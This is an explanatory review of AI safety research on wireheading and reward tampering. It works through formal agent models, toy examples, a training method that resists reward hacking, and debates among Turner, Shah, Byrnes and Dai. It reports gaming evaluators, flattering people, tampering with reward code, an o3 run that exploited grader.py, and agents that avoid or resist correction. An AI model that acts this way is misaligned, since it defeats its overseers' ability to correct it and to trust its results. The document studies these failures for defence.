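- **Ignorant agent:** E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …], assuming that π₁ will choose all later actions
- **Realistic agent:** E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …], assuming that π₂ will choose the next action, π₃ the one after, and so on

The hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility functions it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that rewriting it will change how it acts.

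The paper's example is a chess program that enters its moves as text. It finds a bug that lets it enter a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Suppose each step is one game, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the program wins 60 per cent of its games, and γ is 0.9. If it rewrites its utility function, it will play carelessly from the next game on and win only 10 per cent.

| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
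|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves it alone |

Without the rewrite, every agent expects 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. With the rewrite, the hedonistic agent scores every game at 1, including the present one, so it expects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep playing well. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the present game and 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 from later games.

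Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible score by setting its utility function to 1. An ignorant agent gives the same value to plans that differ only in how they rewrite the agent, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best policy for u₁ may still rewrite itself, but this is harmless because every policy it adopts will also choose the best actions as judged by u₁.

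If the realistic agent considered adopting a policy that would act worse, by the standard of u₁, after some observation it might receive, adopting that policy would have a lower expected value than keeping the present one. An agent that picks the best plan would therefore reject it. This proof covers only situations the agent can reach, so a policy it adopts may still be terrible in situations that never arise.

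The designers don't have to punish rewrites, so the agent can still make useful ones, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way. Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent of this type keeps its program if it switches only for a strict improvement. The later theorem also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

The hedonistic agent could be dangerous after its rewrite. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to collect its perfect scores, and it may be hard to stop. It could also not care whether anyone switches it off. The paper leaves open which conditions lead to which outcome.

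### Easy and hard problems of wireheading

Agents that predict their reward and maximise it have an incentive to hack whatever supplies it, which Abram Demski calls the "easy problem of wireheading" in the essay *Stable Pointers to Value II*. An observation-utility agent, an idea from Daniel Dewey's work in 2011, avoids this problem by using its current utility function to score the futures it imagines. It has no reason to tamper with the function's later output, because that output doesn't affect the score.

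The "hard problem" arises when the designers can't write down the right utility function and have to point to it indirectly, for example through what people like. Suppose the robot's evaluator scores a plan by the rating it expects the resident to give. The robot has no reason to rewrite that evaluator. But it still has a reason to flatter the resident, because today's evaluator gives flattery a high score. Demski notes that agents can usually manipulate any such measure of how much a person likes a plan. (Approval-directed agents, which choose each action by whether a person would approve of it, are one response.)

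*Stable Pointers to Value II* illustrates the problem with an example about building bridges. Designers could train a classifier to recognise bridge-building from camera images and have the agent maximise the classifier's output. The agent could then play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers could add that trick to the training data as a negative example, but they can't think of every trick in advance, and the agent may keep getting smarter while the classifier stays the same.

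The designers could instead have the agent learn a model of the physical world, separately from its goal, and train the classifier on states of that model. A new attempt to fool the classifier with a video of a bridge should then fail, because the model would represent a screen and no bridge. If the agent later revises its model, the designers can retrain the classifier on the same examples.

But people had to label those examples, so the concept "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" fits the labels at least as well as "a bridge going up". More negative examples can't distinguish the two, because whatever people label as negative is negative under both. Cohen's argument about the number on the box and the number the camera records has the same form. Demski suggests asking people to classify imaginary situations in which nobody is labelling anything. For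 that to work, the agent would have to describe its model in terms people can understand, which is itself a hard problem.

### Scoring the state of the world

The classifier on world states resembles Hibbard's proposed model-based utility functions. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model, including parts it can't currently see. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. A film on television changes what he sees without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

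If the cleaning robot worked this way, taping over its sensor wouldn't raise its score. Its model would include the tape, the blank reading and the 60 square metres of dirt, but the score would depend only on the dirt. The tape would also make it harder for the robot to find and remove that dirt.

Hibbard shows this loss in two small worlds where the agent can overwrite its own observations, as with the delusion box. In one, the agent can see a switch that takes a new random setting every four steps, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses the next setting correctly. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. In the other world, the agent never sees the variable it has to guess and must infer it from two others. Their pattern breaks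 with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, so old observations become less useful, and the agent again does better by observing them.

Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a proof about all such agents. They also depend on randomness in the environment. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model gains nothing from further observation, so it loses this reason to keep its sensors clear.

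The designers also have to specify the goal before they know what the agent's model will look like. They might write "John Smith is healthy" and rely on the agent to find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. If the agent finds no match, or the wrong one, it fails. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that a person with a bad enough model has more immediate problems than wireheading. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair.

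The same note connects model-based utility with the choice between judging a future by present values and judging it by future ones. Hibbard's world model predicts that if he became addicted to methamphetamine, he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He values them now, so he judges that future to be bad. A hedonistic agent would judge it by the addict's values.

### Do ordinary learners already use present values?

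It isn't obvious which rule a standard reinforcement learning agent follows. When this question came up under the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one commenter argued that wireheading happens because an agent counts interference with its reward signal as a real gain. The remedy would be to judge plans with the agent's current value model. An agent that values clean floors would then predict that destroying its camera leads to less cleaning.

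Another commenter replied that both model-free and model-based agents already choose actions with their current value function. They knew of no algorithm that predicts how an action would change the agent's own code and then judges the action with the new code. They thought that whether an agent tampers depends on the content of its current value function, which may well favour tampering. For example, a value function that starts out as a copy of the language model GPT-3 might give a high value to typing a command that is supposed to make the agent feel amazingly good. The first commenter agreed "with caveats", offered AIXI as a possible counterexample, and noted that ordinary learners still update their values after destroying the camera.

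The second commenter is right about how the agent makes a single decision. A Q-learning robot compares its current reward forecasts for each action and takes the action with the highest one. But training pushes those forecasts towards the reward the robot will receive, including reward from a corrupted signal. The cleaning robot's current values kept it away from the tape only while it underestimated the reward from covering its sensor.

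An agent's current values therefore stop it from tampering only if they measure something other than future reward. The first commenter ended up close to this view, saying that value should depend on the hidden variables in the agent's world model, whereas a traditional value function approximates the sum of future rewards.

### Treating reward as evidence

A utility function over states of the world avoids the problem, but somebody has to write it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to let the agent learn it from rewards without giving the agent a reason to corrupt them. The agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It starts with a probability C(u) for each candidate function u and updates these probabilities when it sees a reward r in a state s. It values an action a at

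V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and candidate functions. B(s | a) is the agent's probability of reaching state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of seeing reward r there. C(u | s, r) is the updated probability of u.

This isn't enough by itself. In one of their examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions, and the first, which is correct, has a probability of two thirds:

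| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u₂ gives 1 for losing, so the agent would become certain of u₂ and value the loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, V(a) always equals the expected reward, so the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser.

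Their constraint compares two predictions of the reward. B(r | s) is what the agent expects its sensor to report. C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that give state s the score r. An action is allowed only if the two agree, for every reward and every state the action might lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

If the agent loses with a rigged sensor, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3, so the constraint rules the action out. Losing with a working sensor is allowed because B and C then agree, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent therefore aims for the neutral position.

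The constraint works by preventing the agent from choosing actions that bias its evidence about the utility function. When B and C match, the agent's probability for each utility function after seeing the reward, averaged over possible rewards, equals its probability beforehand. The agent can still learn from the reward that arrives, just as you can learn whether there is milk only once you look in the fridge. The value of an allowed action reduces to Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), which does not include the reward.

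The designers only have to compare two of the agent's probabilities. They don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading or find the agent's beliefs about its sensors inside a neural network. Some tampering passes the test. In the neutral position both functions give 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 doesn't change the comparison, but the agent also gains nothing by rigging it.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, combining five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor. The ordinary agent always chose a sensor that reported the maximum reward of 3. In most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with a working sensor. To set up C, they used two states where they knew the sensor worked. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. They leave longer tasks and approximate agreement between B and C as open questions.

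A simpler agent scores every plan with its present average over the candidate utility functions, but it may then have no reason to learn. The online post *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know where the customer is. Suppose there are two possible houses, delivering to the right one is worth 1, and finding out which is right lowers the score by 0.1. The drone's present average values a delivery to either house at 0.5, and finding out first reduces that to 0.4, so the drone flies to either house at random. If the drone instead judges the plan of finding out first by the utility function it will have after it learns the address, the plan is worth 0.9. An agent that learns its goals therefore needs to use its future values in some way, and Everitt and Hutter's constraint is meant to make that safe.

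### Rocks, diamonds and a faulty reward function

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply present values to reinforcement learning under the name current-reward-function optimization. Let θₜ be the settings of the reward program at step t. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future states sₜ. An agent using current-reward-function optimization instead maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ), which evaluates every future state with the settings from step k.

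In the grid with one diamond and two rocks, the faulty settings give +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond until the agent passes the user, who reverses both rewards. The result depends on whether the agent takes into account that new settings will change its later behaviour.

If the agent considers how a correction would change its later behaviour, it reasons like the realistic agent. Today's settings give 2 points a step for two rocks in the goal area and −1 for the diamond. If the user corrects the program, the agent will later deliver the diamond instead of rocks, so it walks around the user and collects rocks. If the agent ignores the effect on its later behaviour, as the ignorant agent does, it expects 2 points a step whether or not the user corrects the program. It therefore doesn't avoid the user, gets the correction and collects the diamond.

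| Agent | In the goal area | Received reward per step | Intended value per step | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises received reward | Diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Uses today's settings, considers later changes | Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Uses today's settings, ignores later changes | Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that protects its settings does worse by the designers' standard than the one that tampers with them. Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user as tampering, because the designers assumed that the agent would let the user correct it. The indifference that put the ignorant chess program at risk is useful here, because an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. They also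 cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA may take them into account.

Both designs rest on assumptions that can fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

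### Deciding what to learn from

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the use of present values into a working training method. Their agents store each experience as a transition, which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and learn from this memory. The method treats each new transition as a possible change to the agent's values and decides whether to let it into memory:

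1. If the reward is close to what the agent's reward model predicted, the agent stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one with the new transition and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
3. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's present reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
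4. It stores the transition if the first copy scores at least as well as the second. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the task.

Each simulated run of n steps gets the score

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward model and Q the value function. Suppose the cleaning robot learned its reward model from honest runs, and tape then falls on its sensor and brings it 60 points for a dirty floor. The copy that trains on this event learns to cover the sensor, and the other copy goes on vacuuming. The present reward model gives the first a score near 0 and the second about 50, so the robot discards the event.

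The training in step 2 has to be long enough to change the copy's behaviour, which took between 500 and 7,500 updates in the grid tasks. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent before and after a single update, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time one update shifts the agent's behaviour towards the hack, its value function and reward model already favour the hack.

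The method has a proven guarantee that depends on the accuracy of the scores. Suppose each copy's score is within ε of its true return, measured by the standard the designers intended. Then an accepted transition can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε, and the method never rejects a transition that would improve it by more than 2ε. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which one score is ε too high and the other ε too low. For example, if ε is 3 square metres, the robot will reject any transition that would lower its true return by more than 6 square metres.

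If the simulation is exact, ε is at most

ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. With γ at 0.95 and n at 30, errors of 0.01 and 0.5 give an ε of about 0.26, so the guarantee allows a loss of about 0.53. The real margin is probably smaller, since the same evaluator scores both copies and many of its errors cancel. On the other hand, the guarantee applies to one transition at a time, so it doesn't exclude a series of small losses that add up.

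### Seven tests

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a way to get undeserved reward:

| Task | Intended goal | Source of undeserved reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays +5, which the agent can use repeatedly only by moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without taking a forbidden shortcut | The shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time |
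| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | A bonus of 50 for holding the arm's tip in a certain small region for 15 steps |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forwards | A faulty sensor that pays for hitting the ground hard at speed |
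| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run | A faulty sensor that pays for running with the front end close to the ground |

Each test was run ten times. The ordinary learners, Double DQN in the grids and TD3 for the robots, learned to exploit the flaws. In all seven tasks, the new method ended with about the same true performance as an agent trained on the intended reward. Training the robots with it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with TD3 alone.

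A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training, trained the agent on that model's rewards and dropped the accept-or-reject check. This matched the agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, so in those five most of the protection may come from using a reward model that had not been trained on the hack. In Absent Supervisor, though, true performance collapsed without the check. Freezing the reward model prevents one kind of inflation but still leaves the agent open to model exploitation. In one of the ten Ant runs, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve while its true performance collapsed.

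The method also needs initial data without any hacking, because otherwise the reward model cannot distinguish progress from hacking. For the grid tasks, the researchers collected this data in safe versions without the bucket or the switch. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely trigger the faults. In Box Moving, an agent with no initial training hacked like the ordinary learner. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 steps of initial training, and all of them did after 300. If the cleaning robot's initial data included the accident with the tape, its reward model would predict 60 points for a covered sensor from the start, and the check would allow the robot to apply more tape.

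The tomato task needed more than good initial data because the bucket changes what the agent sees. A simulation based on those observations would show healthy tomatoes everywhere, and the evaluator would score them highly. The researchers therefore supplied a world model that tracked the real tomatoes, which they compare to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. Outside a simulation, someone would have to build or train such a model, which is much of the original problem. In the main tests, the method also used the true rules of the simulated world to compare the two copies. It worked with a learned world model in Box Moving, the only task where they tried one.

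The check became less reliable when the world looked different from the initial data. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only how the grid looked, but the reward model's predictions became inaccurate and the agent detected hacking less consistently.

### Resistance to correction

An agent that protects its current values also protects any mistakes its designers made in specifying them. Everitt and colleagues (2016) list this as the first drawback of the realistic agent, which will resist if its designers try to replace a wrong u₁. If the designers meant u₁ to change as the agent learns, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop itself from exploring, because random actions usually lower the expected score. Opryshko and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem in their own method, where an evaluator with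 bad initial preferences can entrench them by rejecting the experiences that would correct it.

Everitt and colleagues describe designs that plan for corrections. In one, the agent maximises the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Avoiding the user wouldn't change that prediction. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy. Since it benefits from learning what the user wants, it might also question the user more forcefully than the user would like.

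### Fooling an evaluator that stays the same

A realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but if that function just returns the reward, the program may still alter the software that runs the board to make it report wins. The 2016 theorem doesn't cover this case, because only the input to the utility function changes. Similarly, a robot whose evaluator counts readings of "no dirt" will reject a rewrite of that evaluator but will still cover its sensor with tape.

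Model-based utility is one answer, since it scores the agent's beliefs instead of its sensor readings. Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Suppose the robot stores its belief about a room as two numbers, the probabilities that the room is clean and that it is dirty. After further training, the robot might store them in the opposite order. A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of "clean" would reward the robot for believing that the room is dirty. Even if the order never changes, the robot may find unusual beliefs that the reward function wrongly scores as a clean room.

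## Wanting a high score or wanting the thing scored

A robot's evaluator may wrongly score some unusual beliefs as if they showed a clean room, but the robot might never form those beliefs by chance. Whether it looks for them depends on whether it wants a high score or a clean room. In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner distinguishes agents that want their plans to score highly from agents that want the outcome the score is supposed to measure. He urges designers to give up on agents that want high scores.

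### Two children

Turner imagines a mother whose son fools around at school, and supposes she could choose what he wants. If she makes him want to do whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, Turner calls him evaluation-child. If she makes him want to work hard and behave well, Turner calls him value-child.

At first the two boys behave alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them, and as he gets smarter he learns where her judgment fails. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that keep her son near the gym, and he starts to spend less time on his work. Much later, he works out that if he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at the right angle, his imagined mother will give a rating of 10 million instead of her usual 8 or 9. He does it because he wants high ratings.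 Value-child could be just as clever, but he wouldn't do this, because he cares about working hard and writing those symbols isn't hard work.

The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. The agent wants a high evaluation of its plans and little else.
2. No evaluator that people can build will rate every possible plan correctly, so some bad plans get extremely high ratings.
3. A capable agent that searches widely will find some of those plans.
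4. By the agent's own standard, they are better than any honest plan, so it will carry one out.

Premise 1 is about what the trained agent wants, not how its designers trained it. Scoring an agent's behaviour during training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants high scores. The evaluator also doesn't have to exist anywhere the agent could tamper with it. It could be a hypothetical Albert Einstein, who rates a plan after thinking about it for a while.

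Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an agent as intelligent as the one it judges. One reason is that an agent with ten possible actions at each step has 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans, and the evaluator may fail if it badly overrates just one. Turner describes this as the optimizer's curse at full strength, because the agent searches for the evaluator's errors instead of running into them by accident.

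Value-child can make mistakes too. In an example from the discussion of the essay, he reads some popular neuroscience, asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and dies. Turner accepts that this could happen, but points out that value-child wasn't looking for a plan he would overrate.

The difference shows once an agent learns that some of its forecasts are wrong. Suppose the cleaning robot discovers that it forecasts cleaning 90 square metres on any route with enough sharp turns, in a flat that has only 60. If it wants clean floors, it would stop trusting those forecasts, but if it wants high forecasts, it would start choosing routes with many sharp turns.

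### Where value-child gets his values

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agrees that an agent that searches for high ratings will tend to find the evaluator's errors. But he asks how the mother produced value-child. She might instead have produced "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

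In Shah's other example, designers want an AI to make diamonds. During training, the AI holds a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, and the trainer mistakes the picture for real diamonds and rewards it. This teaches the AI to want pictures of diamonds. An agent seeking high ratings would exploit the same mistake, but here the mistake happens during training and shapes what the agent wants.

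Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. If one person is obsessed with pink diamonds and another with white ones, superintelligent versions of both would still make diamonds, whereas an AI that wants high estimates of the number of diamonds might make none. Shah answers that some errors in values are much worse than a preference for pink. An AI that learned to want pretty, transparent rocks might make diamonds during training and later fill the universe with quartz.

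Turner's approach has one advantage, which is that a trainer has to judge only what the agent does in training. An evaluator that the agent is trying to fool has to withstand every plan the agent ever thinks of, including plans it thinks of after becoming much smarter. Shah doubts that this makes value-child safe. He expects that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through carelessness, so an agent with good values would also need the wisdom to handle new abilities. He thinks designers would have to teach that wisdom to either type of agent, probably from human examples.

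### Considering only a few plans

Turner also argues that real agents don't compare every possible plan. He says he usually considers three at most. Comparing so few plans does limit the optimizer's curse.

Shah objects that someone still has to explain where the three plans came from. If the agent produced each one through a long search for high ratings, the list is short only because the agent had already done the selecting. The agent could stick to plans that resemble ones people have already tried, which Shah thinks would make it safer for a while, but eventually people will want new plans. It could choose from a set of safe plans, but somebody has to say which plans are safe. An agent that hardly selects its plans at all probably isn't very capable.

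Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, thinks that searching more widely makes him more likely to find an unusually good plan, but also more likely to be taken in by a terrible one. People consider few plans and still join cults and fall for scams. An AI that could do the work of a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner replies that most people who fall for such ideas have been misled by someone else, but Dai thinks many harmful ideologies came from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions.

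They also disagree about whether an AI that limits its search can compete. Dai worries that it will lose to one that doesn't. Turner thinks unlimited search wastes effort, because the agent has to find plans that would fool it and then defend itself against them.

### Whether an evaluator can guard itself

Shah thinks designers could build an evaluator that is hard to exploit. It would receive each plan along with all the reasoning behind it. It would reject any plan to search for the evaluator's errors, and any plan to make the agent much smarter without improving the evaluator too. It wouldn't have to judge every plan correctly, as long as this particular agent couldn't find the plans it misjudges.

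Dai suggests something similar for one of Turner's examples, in which people have 5,000 years to judge a plan. Dai would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI assistants without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely, he would return an error. Turner answers that some plan will get through unless the whole procedure is perfectly robust. This seems to overlook that a plan can't mislead a judge who hasn't read it. But a judge who returns an error whenever he is unsure would also reject many good plans, including most of those that people couldn't have thought of themselves.

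Another commenter considers how an agent would rate the search itself. Suppose the agent considers the plan "look through every possible plan and carry out the one I rate highest". If it knows that its ratings are imperfect estimates of something it cares about, it can predict that this search would find a plan that it overrates, and so give the search a low rating. Evaluation-child would rate the search highly, because he cares about the ratings themselves.

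Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, thinks Turner's essay conflates two situations. In one, an agent considers several plans and part of it rates them. Byrnes regards this as close to a tautology for people, who do what they feel motivated to do. In the other, the agent also has a concept of its own ratings and makes plans to raise them, as a hedonist does when he works out what will make him feel good and then does it. Turner said he could find no real disagreement with Byrnes. Turner's argument is therefore a reason to avoid making the evaluator's output the goal, but not a reason to avoid planning or evaluators.

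### Approval-directed agents

In the 2010s, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that takes only actions its human supervisor would approve of. Such an agent wouldn't lie to the supervisor, because the supervisor wouldn't want it to.

Turner thinks his argument rules out this design if the agent's ultimate aim is a high approval rating. The danger depends on how many actions the agent can choose from. If the robot can make only ten movements, a designer can check the rating of each. If an action can be any 200-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible messages. Almost all are gibberish, but some could receive undeserved approval.

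Byrnes defends the idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), using a comparison that Abram Demski made in 2018. An observation-utility agent judges a rewrite with its current evaluator. Similarly, an approval-directed agent can judge a plan by what its supervisor thinks now instead of what the supervisor will think once the plan has worked.

A cleaning robot that wants a high rating will flatter the resident if that raises the rating. Suppose the robot instead chooses plans by how the resident would rate them now. The resident might give a 2 to a plan to flatter them into overrating dirty floors and an 8 to a plan to vacuum properly, so the robot vacuums.

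Byrnes thinks human pride already works this way. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest because he admires Hugh, who thinks honesty matters. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan becomes unattractive. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward that people feel when their self-image matches what someone they admire would want them to be. He adds that other motives can outweigh this reward.

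People consider several plans a second, and an AI might consider billions in total, so no supervisor could rate them all. The agent would need a learned imitation of the supervisor, which might be wrong or lack the knowledge to rate some plans. For example, an agent inventing new technology might wonder whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. Today's supervisor wouldn't know what that means, so an imitation of that supervisor couldn't judge the idea.

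Christiano had his own proposals for solving these problems, but Byrnes doesn't expect them to work and says he has no plan to replace them. Dai asks what would correct the imagined supervisor if its approval drifted from what is good. Byrnes replies that he is studying how pride works in the brain, not proposing to copy it into an AI. Human pride also has the weakness Dai describes. For example, Alex might persuade himself that a lie is only tact, and the Hugh he imagines might agree.

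### Whether training on reward creates a desire for reward

Training an agent on reward might make it seek high scores even if its designers don't want that, though Turner argued in 2022 that this is not the usual result. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The cleaning robot would be a reward optimizer if it consistently chose 60 points and a dirty flat over no points and a clean flat.

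Turner was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning a forecast for each action. In the simplest version, after the agent takes action a in state s, the update is

θ ← θ + ηG∇log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's settings, η is the step size and G is the return that followed the action. The last term, ∇log π(a | s), is the direction to move the settings to make that action more likely. The return only determines how far they move.

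Suppose the robot is equally likely to vacuum or wait, and it vacuums and gets a return of 1. If the policy stores one number for each action and η is 0.1, the update raises the number for vacuuming by 0.05 and lowers the number for waiting by 0.05. The robot's chance of vacuuming next time rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent, but the update doesn't give it an idea of reward or a desire for more.

Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most people are thinking about the pizza, but if someone was thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the taste strengthens that thought too, and they become a little more of a hedonist.

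One objection is that reinforcement learning provably finds the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent tries everything. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually cross the world to take the most rewarding drug. Another objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but such agents need not want reward above all else. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people don't care about that above all else. Training also selects for any traits that go with getting reward. If the robot gets reward only when it cleans, training favours robots that want clean floors just as much as it favours robots that want points.

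Turner also expects an intelligent agent to protect the wants it has already acquired. A robot that wants to clean would leave its own reward button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again instead of cleaning. If the robot might press the button by accident before it understands this, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until then.

That advice is a large concession, because the cleaning robot covered its sensor by accident and learned from the result. The robot also learns to forecast reward, so it is closer to wanting reward than a policy-gradient agent is. Turner expected his main conclusions to hold for other learning methods but accepted that AIXI would seek reward.

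### Weak and strong wireheading drives

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers an agent that plans with a learned world model. Its value function assigns desirability to concepts in that model, which may include the agent's own reward signal. An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a strong drive wants only reward. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has something like the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

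He gives two main reasons why the reward signal might get little of the credit for a reward. One is timing. If learning mainly credits whatever the agent was thinking about just before a surprising reward, the reward signal arrives too late to get much of the credit.

The other reason is that the first good predictor tends to keep its place, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". Suppose candy brings a child a reward of 10, and the learning rule is driven by

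error = reward − (value of candy + value of the brain signal)

The child learns about candy first, so the value of candy rises to 10 and the error falls to 0. Years later, the child learns that eating candy also causes a certain signal in the brain. That signal predicts the reward just as well, but no error is left to raise its value, so it stays at 0. Byrnes compares this to blocking in animals. The order of learning matters because, if the child had known about both from the start and learning had divided the credit equally, each would have ended up with a value of 5.

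Even a weak desire for reward could lead to tampering if the reward has no upper limit. Suppose the robot values each clean square metre at 1 and each point of reward at 0.2. Vacuuming 50 square metres for 50 points is then worth 60, while covering the sensor for 60 points is worth 12, so it vacuums. But if it could edit the reward program to return more than 300 points, tampering would be worth more than vacuuming.

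An agent without a wireheading drive isn't necessarily safe. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives an example much like Hibbard's about methamphetamine. The brain's reward function would reward taking an addictive drug, but many people avoid it because their learned value function gives the plan a low score. Some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's reward, and so edit their own reward function to match their values.

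This is a success for the person, but a programmer who relied on the reward function to control an AI could lose control in the same way. The AI might refuse the training its programmers planned, or change the reward function so that it no longer interfered with the AI's goals. Training would correct a bad plan only after the AI had carried it out, and by then the AI might have copied itself to another computer.

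### The case for expecting tampering

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take the danger of reward-seeking more seriously than Turner does. Citing Cohen's earlier work, they say that if an agent can take control of its reward and protect itself, doing so is the best way to maximise reward. They also argue that the more computing power an agent has for planning, the more harm a small flaw in its goal can cause.

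The claim about the best strategy is true of an agent that maximises reward. Applying it to trained agents also requires assuming that better training brings them closer to maximising reward in new situations. Turner's example of evolution counts against that assumption, because people became very capable without coming to want what evolution selected for.

But training can push an agent towards tampering even if the agent doesn't want reward at the outset. It only has to tamper once during training, for any reason. Turner's safeguard of keeping the button out of reach is hard to apply to language models that write software, because they often work on the same computer as the tests that score them. In one transcript from a training run of OpenAI's o3, the model found a file called grader.py and added irrelevant text to its own code because the file checked for that text.

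### Early evidence from language models

Bengio and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested for reward tampering. They trained a version of the language model Claude on a series of tasks in which it could cheat in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. In the last task, it had access to the code that computed its reward, and it rewrote that code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

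Bengio and colleagues treat the attempts as a warning, while Turner takes their rarity as support for his view. The study shows that training on milder cheating can occasionally lead to tampering, but it is weak evidence about later models, which are far more capable and have had much more reinforcement learning.

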